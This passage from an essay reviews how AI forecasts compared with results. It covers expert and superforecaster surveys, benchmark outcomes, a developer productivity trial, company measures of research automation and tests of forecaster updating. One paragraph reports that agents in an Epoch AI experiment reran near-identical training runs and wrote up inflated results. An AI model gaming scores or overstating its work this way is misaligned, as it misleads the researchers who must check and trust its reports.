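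The sample was tiny, and METR presents the results as only suggestive. With ten superforecasters, the median depends on the two middle forecasts, and on some questions participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. A few may have understood effective compute differently from the organisers. Still, the pilot suggests why a benchmark record can impress the public but barely change expert forecasts.

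### LEAP's panel and its surveys

When the institute launched LEAP publicly in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts. It also includes about 60 superforecasters and a larger group from the general public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a typical turnout of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 97 worked on policy at think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry.

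LEAP's experts are therefore a different population from the AI researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. Fewer than a quarter of those who answered wave 2 were computer scientists. This may matter less than it seems, because the institute found few differences between expert groups in the first three waves. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, only slightly more than chance would produce.

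Each survey, or wave, has its own subject, and most do not ask when AI will reach a milestone. Little of the record concerns research automation, as six of the first ten waves show.

| Wave | Survey dates | Subject | Bearing on research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summer 2025 | AI progress by 2030 and impact by 2040 | One scenario includes very fast AI research |
| 2 | 18 August to 15 September 2025 | AI in science and medicine | Mostly indirect |
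| 4 | 20 November to 20 December 2025 | AI research and development | A programming benchmark as an indicator |
| 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Long-term capabilities and impact | AGI dates and METR's time horizon |
| 9 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | Major risks | Effects of slow or rapid progress |
| 10 | 16 June to 7 July 2026 | Benefits | Effects of slow or rapid progress |

### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

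Wave 1 described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the state of AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI shortens years of research to days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. In the slow scenario, AI does basic research tasks and about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs.

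LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the level of AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, which would have meant nearly a one-in-four chance of such powerful research systems within about five years.

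Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecast can give a candidate 55% of the vote and a 90% chance of winning, and neither number determines the other.

Two panelists with very different beliefs could both predict a 23% share for the rapid scenario. One could be sure that 2030 will look like the moderate scenario but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The other could give the rapid scenario a 23% chance and expect everyone to recognise it if it arrives, so that the predicted share averages 23% even though the actual share would be either 0% or 100%.

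On 2 December 2025, Bouchard noted that the Forecasting Research Institute had reworded its report, which now gave 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expected to choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same correction to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The forecasts did not change, but with the corrected wording they do not support any particular probability of research automation by 2030.

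Bouchard had first raised a different objection, that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. Panelists who expected AI to stagnate had no option that matched their view, and calling the lowest option "slow" could have pulled their answers upward. Bouchard pointed out that the slow scenario included robots that could do some household chores by the end of 2030, while Metaculus users did not expect such robots until mid-2032.

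Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Murphy added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Murphy also said that asking about the panel's future votes let the institute reward accurate answers. Some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which suggests that they also disagreed about what AI could do in 2025. There was no second version of the question to compare, so nobody can say how much the choice of scenarios affected the results.

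### A programming forecast that failed within weeks

In the wave on AI research and development, experts forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

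A quarter of the superforecasters had expected much faster progress, predicting at least 60% by 2030. But the typical forecast was far too low. The institute noted that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks in earlier work.

The size of the miss is less certain than its direction because, as one commenter on the institute's post pointed out, the test contained only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had solved one problem each, though between them they had solved three different ones. The experts had forecast about two solved problems in 2026, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

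Luck could explain part of this result. If a model had a 14% chance of solving each problem and its attempts were independent, it would solve at least five about 5% of the time. Several models competed for the record, which made a lucky score more likely. Even so, the jump from one solved problem to five is hard to reconcile with the experts' view that AI would not solve a third of them until 2030.

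Because such problems are only one part of research, a forecaster could badly underestimate progress on them and still be right about how long the rest of the job will take.

LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting skill. After the results came out in February 2026, the forecasting company Good Judgment objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers (*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July the institute had announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test. Good Judgment and de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, both have a commercial interest in the subject.

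### The forecasts of spring 2026

LEAP first repeated an earlier question in Wave 8, when it asked again about AI's impact by 2040. Over about nine months, the superforecasters' mean forecast rose by 0.39 levels, from 7.50 to 7.89, on the scale where electricity ranks at 8. The experts' mean rose by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07.

The superforecasters' forecasts rose more than the experts', narrowing the gap between the two groups from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The outcome that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest changed from a "technology of the decade" in 2025 to a "technology of the century" in 2026. In the XPT, the two groups did not converge in this way during four months of debate. Superforecasters may respond more to events than to debate, but the two projects asked about different things and involved different samples.

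Only about two-thirds of the panel's experts and superforecasters answered both times. The comparison uses only their answers, so a change in who responded cannot explain the rise. It could still overstate the change in the whole panel if the people who dropped out revised their forecasts less than those who stayed.

In the same wave, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026, and one model came close to the median forecasts before the survey closed. METR's record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

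The experts seem to have expected the long-run trend to roughly continue. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, which over the rest of the year means a doubling time of about seven months, close to the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues had found for 2019 to 2025. Greenblatt's faster estimate for 2025, a doubling every 135 days, would have given about five and a half hours. One model's result is not enough to establish which rate was right, but it was only 18 minutes below the experts' forecast with almost eight months of the year left.

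The longer-range forecasts were even more cautious. The median expert gave 2030 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of reaching an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. The median superforecaster gave 2028, and the public 2037. If the horizon reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours around September 2027. The experts therefore either expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or did not check their two answers against each other.

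### Why the AGI dates look earlier than they are

The best-known results from wave 8 are the AGI dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Panelists first gave the probability of this, with a median of 80% in both groups, and then said when it would happen if it did. The dates therefore leave out a 20% chance that it won't happen.

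Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough overall forecast.

| By the year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises evenly. This is approximate because it combines medians from two questions that individual panelists may have answered very differently. But a conditional date of 2050 is clearly not directly comparable to the median dates from Metaculus or AI Impacts.

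Like the disputed question about 2030, the AGI question depends on what other panelists will say. But LEAP asked for the probability that a majority would agree, so the answers to the AGI question are real probabilities. The panel may still be slow to agree, and if some experts kept doubting that AI met the definition after it had done so, the forecast date would be later than the date AI met it.

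Comparing LEAP with other surveys can give the wrong direction of change. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and in 2026 LEAP's experts gave a later date for a milestone that excludes physical work. The later date more likely reflects the different people and questions than experts becoming more cautious while AI improved rapidly, since answers to LEAP's own repeated question moved slightly the other way.

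For superforecasters, the closest comparison with 2022 is the Bostrom question. In the XPT, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. In LEAP, their forecasts imply about a 40% chance (80% multiplied by 50%) that most panelists would agree on AGI by 2047. The doubling suggests that superforecasters now expect general AI sooner, but its size is unreliable because the XPT question relied on one philosopher's judgment, while LEAP used a panel's vote on a detailed definition.

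The two later waves, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, mostly describe what panelists expect if AI progress is slow or rapid. For example, the median expert put US life expectancy in 2100 at 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Such forecasts show how much panelists think the pace of AI matters, but not which pace they expect. The last of these surveys closed in July 2026, four months before METR's report on faster research at Anthropic.

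## How the forecasts compared with results

Nobody can yet score forecasts of full research automation, because the median dates have not arrived. But forecasters also predicted benchmark scores, company revenue and the dates of narrower tasks, and many of those forecasts now have results. Most of those underestimated progress. The main exception comes from a randomised trial in which programmers and outside experts expected AI to speed up the programmers' work, but it slowed them down.

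### Benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results, including those for four questions on AI progress. Three were based on the benchmarks MATH (problems from high-school mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025.

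The table shows the probability that each group had given, in 2022, to the result that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single low probability for something that then happened is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. The four failures are also related, because better language models raised performance on all four tests. But the chance of all four results occurring together can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. Someone who held all four of the superforecasters' views would therefore have given the combination a chance of at most 2.3%, and someone who held the experts' views would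 have given it at most 8.6%.

Superforecasters had underestimated progress on two of these benchmarks before, in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran on the forecasting site Hypermind in mid-2021. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence compares the forecasts with the scores of June 2022. Superforecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. They expected about 13% on MATH and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

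Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH in 2021 was lower still. His mid-2022 forecasts were much better. A year later, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him. Sarma and colleagues rank Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated in these contests, and say the Hypermind superforecasters' forecasts fell furthest below the results. Steinhardt's high ranking fits his 2022 forecasts but not his 2021 forecast for MATH.

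The XPT participants overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

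The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. As a result, their errors were smaller than the superforecasters' on AI but larger on climate technology. The AI experts' better record may partly reflect optimism about their own field, as well as knowledge of it.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

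### Tasks that became feasible early

In AI Impacts' surveys, AI researchers forecast when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander used three judges' rulings to compare the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with what AI could do by 2023. The 2016 forecasts looked well balanced, with six tasks arriving before the median date and six after it. According to Planned Obsolescence, games and robotics had progressed more slowly than the researchers expected, while language and programming had progressed faster. AI research consists largely of language and programming, so by that pattern AI would be able to do it sooner than the average task.

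The 2022 forecasts look much worse. Nine tasks became feasible before their median forecast dates and none after, and eight of the nine did so outside the researchers' 90% intervals.

The count of nine tasks early and none late exaggerates the error, however, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no task could yet have been late when Alexander wrote. The size of the misses is better evidence. The judges ruled that ChatGPT, released a few months after the survey, could do five tasks that researchers had expected to be four to ten years away.

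The task closest to AI research was writing Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, which sorts a list. Respondents in 2022 forecast that AI would do this in 2025, but the judges thought it had already done so in 2021. Some respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future would not include something AI could already do, or they may have had a stricter standard in mind than the judges. These explanations fit the five ChatGPT tasks less well, because no system had achieved those when the survey closed.

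Researchers also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. They expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* before it did anything else on the list, but it still could not do so in 2023.

Grace and colleagues report that respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave AI at least an even chance of fine-tuning a language model without help by 2028. AI agents seem to have done this early. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol planned and ran its own training experiments and slightly improved on a strong baseline. It seems to have done so by copying known methods, but the survey task does not require a new method.

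The match is not exact, because Epoch AI supplied a codebase to start from, while AI Impacts specified a one-sentence description. The forecast dates for the survey's other two research tasks, replicating a paper and running a study, are too far in the future to score.

### Forecasts for 2025 from AI Digest's readers

One group's benchmark forecasts were much closer to the results. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

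Five of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. On RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's result scores 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software issues, Cybench uses problems from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld consists of simple tasks on a computer desktop. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A sixth question was about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

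| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though partly by luck. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. For FrontierMath, the median of forecasts made before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it, so the combined median fell between the two.

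SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the group overestimated progress. The median forecast implied a gain of about 16 percentage points over o3's score, but the actual gain was about nine. Many respondents had argued that laboratories would train their models specifically for this benchmark. The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores that might suggest their models were dangerous.

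The revenue forecast had the largest error. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Using end-of-year figures would have raised it to about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and roughly 110 to 150 people did so for each question. On the benchmarks, the intervals contained the result 70% to 87% of the time, so people judged their uncertainty fairly well. For revenue, the intervals contained the result only 58% of the time.

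The 421 respondents were far from representative of AI researchers. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had forecast HLMI for 2047. Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents thought HLMI had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

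People who follow benchmarks closely and choose to enter a forecasting survey about them should be better than most at predicting next year's scores. The accuracy of AI Digest's respondents is therefore weak evidence of how well surveyed researchers or superforecasters would have done. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel badly underestimated scores on a programming benchmark that same December. The AI Digest result also doesn't show that its respondents could predict events ten years away.

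Members of the AI Futures Project, who expected research automation unusually early, did well overall. The project reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st among just over 400 forecasters. But Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, the benchmark closest to AI research, because they expected faster progress than occurred.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

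Forecasters made a large error in the other direction when they predicted how much AI would help experienced programmers. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for about five years on average.

The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR then compared how long tasks took when AI was allowed and when it wasn't.

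| Estimate | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the trial | 24% less |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Outside economists | 39% less |
| Outside machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecast works out to 76 minutes with AI, the machine-learning experts' forecast to 62, and the measured result to 119. The interval around the measured result runs from about 102 to 140 minutes, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but all the forecasts are well below that range.

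The setting was hard for AI because the developers already knew their code very well and their projects had high standards that the models often failed to meet. A newcomer to the same code might have benefited. The trial tested tools from early 2025, before coding agents became widely useful, so it does not show that AI slows programmers down today.

Even after doing the work, the developers believed that AI had saved them time, which was almost as wrong as their forecast. This is a reason to be cautious about any estimate of AI's benefits that relies on users' impressions, including the surveys of Anthropic employees in the AI Futures Project's forecast.

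METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero effect.

By then, such a trial was becoming hard to run. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial understated its benefit. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered its data too weak to show by how much. The original forecasters may therefore have been right to predict a speedup but expected it too early.

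### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored in October 2026

The following year's forecasts were again mostly too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had been less wrong, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

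| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath: 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro: 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success: 3 hours (most panelists), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic: $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's figure for LiveCodeBench Pro is well above the 33% that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain the difference. His forecast was lower than both figures.

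Like the 2023 check on AI Impacts' tasks, Todd's review came too early to show which forecasts were too high. In October 2026, the record score could already have passed a forecast for December, but a score below the forecast still had time to rise. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. These problems could make mixed results look like a pattern of underestimates, but they can't explain the gap between a forecast of 32% and a result of 94%.

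He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also measured benchmark progress in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

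Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on whether progress is measured in percentage points or in odds. The best score rose from 2% to about 40% in roughly a year, a gain of 38 points, or a 33-fold increase in the odds. Adding points at the same rate for nine more months gives about 69% in September 2026. Multiplying the odds at the same rate gives about 90%, much closer to the actual 94%.

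The researchers AI Impacts surveyed were less accurate on mathematics than on almost anything else. Todd reports that in the survey's December 2024 round, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. He writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. Todd's own forecast was little better, at a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

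Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on national output or employment by 2026, and Todd agrees that no large effect had appeared. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

*AI 2027* has a mixed record too. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But measurable progress overall has been slower than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated it at about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaging by category. Counting each prediction separately gave 75% or 84%, which they considered less reliable.

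### How much research AI could do by late 2026

A high benchmark score does not show that AI can automate research. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems have clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks in parallel. By late 2026, AI companies had begun to publish measurements of actual AI research work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate between March and October rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

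Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. An average success rate doesn't show this difference, and the type of work agents did worst could delay a project even if they did the rest well.

These are among the most direct measurements of partial research automation, but they don't isolate improvements in the models. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to delegate the tasks that agents handle well, the success rate would have risen even with the same model. It would understate the models' improvement if researchers started delegating harder tasks.

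In autumn 2025, OpenAI also set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had succeeded. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company judged its own success, and the definition allows a lot of human help. In October, its agents still failed to finish about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks by themselves. People still set research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

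Epoch AI tested whether agents could also produce the ideas. According to Owen and Bye, it gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and told them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their work with a method from a recent paper, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

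On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Epoch AI reduced this to 15% after adjusting for how much the technique slowed training and excluding gains outside the rules. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. A human researcher would have had to check everything, which reduces the time an agent saves.

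Newer models that had already been exposed to the paper did better but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but stopped after several failed experiments. These models did not need to come up with the idea, so carrying it out must also have been difficult.

The test covers a single innovation, so it can't show how often agents would succeed across AI research. But it is closer to a researcher's whole job than most benchmarks, because the agent has to find an idea, test it and decide what to try next. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a separate trial on Epoch AI's own work, in which none of six models met the standard the institute sets for its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the institute's general index of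 AI capabilities.

In its October 2026 account, Google DeepMind also distinguished the amount of work AI does from its effect on progress. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of model capabilities had kept rising steadily, and it saw no significant speed-up from AI. However, in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

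METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had accelerated 1.9-fold contrasts with Google DeepMind's October account. The two companies may differ, or their indexes may measure progress differently. Either way, people still played a large part in AI research at the end of 2026. This is consistent with even the earliest forecasts of full research automation, which put it in 2027 or later.

### Near accuracy and distant dates

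There is little evidence so far that accuracy on questions about 2025 shows whose dates for research automation to trust. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between accuracy on the first 38 questions and forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100. Those forecasts concern the size of long-term risks, so they are only indirect evidence about who is right on dates.

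The AI Digest survey allows a closer comparison because respondents also gave a date for high-level machine intelligence. Those who expected it by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 for their forecasts of the five benchmarks, and those who expected it later had a mean of +0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny, since individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

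The group's accuracy on benchmarks is weak evidence for when HLMI will arrive, because people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it earlier. The AI Futures Project noted that the group's median benchmark forecasts were about right and its median HLMI date was 2030, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. The same reasoning would support the later dates too.

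Epoch AI suggests that benchmark results may not settle the disagreement about when HLMI will arrive, because people expect it late for different reasons. Some think benchmark scores will rise slowly, while others expect the scores to rise quickly but doubt that they measure what matters. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil differ mainly on whether the scores measure what matters, so they could agree about every score for 2025 and still be decades apart on HLMI.

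Forecasts of how much AI speeds up real research would test that disagreement more directly. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project asked about this speed-up in their 2026 survey, which closed in January, before most of that year's evidence about research inside AI companies appeared.

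## Did forecasters move too little or too much?

Most AI forecasts that have come due were too low. That alone does not show that forecasters underreacted, because someone can start from a poor estimate and then revise it correctly. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. The odds should triple, raising the probability to about 3%. If the event happens soon afterwards, the forecast was badly wrong because the original 1% was too low, even though the revision was correct.

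Testing for underreaction requires comparing successive forecasts of the same event. Economists have developed several such tests, mostly for economic forecasts. When applied to AI forecasts, they give some evidence of both slow updating and swings, but no firm answer about research automation.

### Why revisions should be hard to predict

If forecasters expect to hold a higher probability next month, they have reason to hold it today. Let π_t be the probability a forecaster gives at time t. For a rational forecaster,

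E[π_{t+1} | what the forecaster knows at time t] = π_t

Forecasters who underreact to new evidence adjust to it gradually, so they tend to follow one upward revision with another. Those who overreact tend to follow an upward revision with a downward one, because they later reverse part of the change.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this rule into a test that works even if nobody knows what the right forecast was. They measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at certainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes:

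movement = (π₁ − π₀)² + (π₂ − π₁)² + …

A rational forecaster's predictions move, on average, as much as their uncertainty falls. More movement than that suggests overreaction, and less suggests underreaction.

Suppose two forecasters both start at 20% for an event that eventually happens. Both end at 100%, so the uncertainty in each forecast falls from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to zero.

| Invented forecaster | Probabilities given (%) | Movement | Uncertainty removed |
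|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 8 × 0.1² = 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Swinging | 20, 50, 30, 60, 100 | 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.38 | 0.16 |

The steady forecaster moved half as much as expected, and the one whose forecasts swung moved more than twice as much as expected. Neither series proves that the forecaster moved too little or too much, because actual and expected movement are equal only on average.

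Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who watches two coin tosses and forecasts the probability that both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, and the total movement is 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty, as expected for a rational forecaster. But in any single case, the movement is either one-third or five-thirds of the uncertainty removed.

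A single series can show overreaction only if its movement is very large. Movement is never negative, so a rational forecaster's movement can exceed 20 times its expected value at most 5% of the time. For a forecast that starts at 20%, that threshold is 3.2, and the swinging forecaster's movement was only 0.38. Augenblick and Rabin derive somewhat lower limits, but a single series can't rule out a rational forecaster by moving too little. They advise pooling series until the total movement is at least 3.

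In pooled forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement was 20% greater than the uncertainty removed, so people who forecast such questions have tended to overreact slightly. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. The same AI forecasters could therefore overreact to a minor model release and underreact to a major advance.

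### Revisions and later errors

If outcomes are available, an analyst can check whether forecasts should have moved further. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, tested professional economic forecasts in this way. The regression is

outcome − forecast = α + β × (latest revision) + noise

If β is zero, the revision does not predict the remaining error. If β is 0.5, when forecasters raise an inflation forecast by two points, inflation turns out on average to be one point higher than the new forecast, so they should have raised it by three. A positive β therefore means forecasters underreacted, and a negative β means they overreacted.

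Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on 22 series of forecasts for variables such as GDP, unemployment and interest rates. For most series, individual forecasters overreacted while the average of their forecasts underreacted.

Individual forecasters can overreact while their average underreacts, because they see different evidence. If ten people each see a different piece of news that justifies raising a forecast by one point, and each raises theirs by 1.5 points, all ten have overreacted. But their average has risen by only 1.5 points, when the ten pieces of news together justified a rise of ten. In the model that Bordalo and colleagues fitted, people reacted about 50% more strongly to their own evidence than they should have.

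A slow-moving survey median therefore does not show that individual forecasters update too slowly. The explanation fits AI forecasts less well, because anyone can read about a new model. But some evidence spreads slowly. Anthropic's data on faster research stayed inside the company for about a year, and a researcher who never uses coding agents may not know what they can do.

Nobody can run this regression on forecast dates for research automation yet, because the outcome isn't known. One alternative is to test whether each revision to a forecast predicts the next. This can be done without outcomes, but it requires many revisions by the same people.

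### A date that stands still has moved

These tests apply to probabilities, but most AI forecasts are median dates. A rational forecaster's median date often moves later just because time passes without the event happening.

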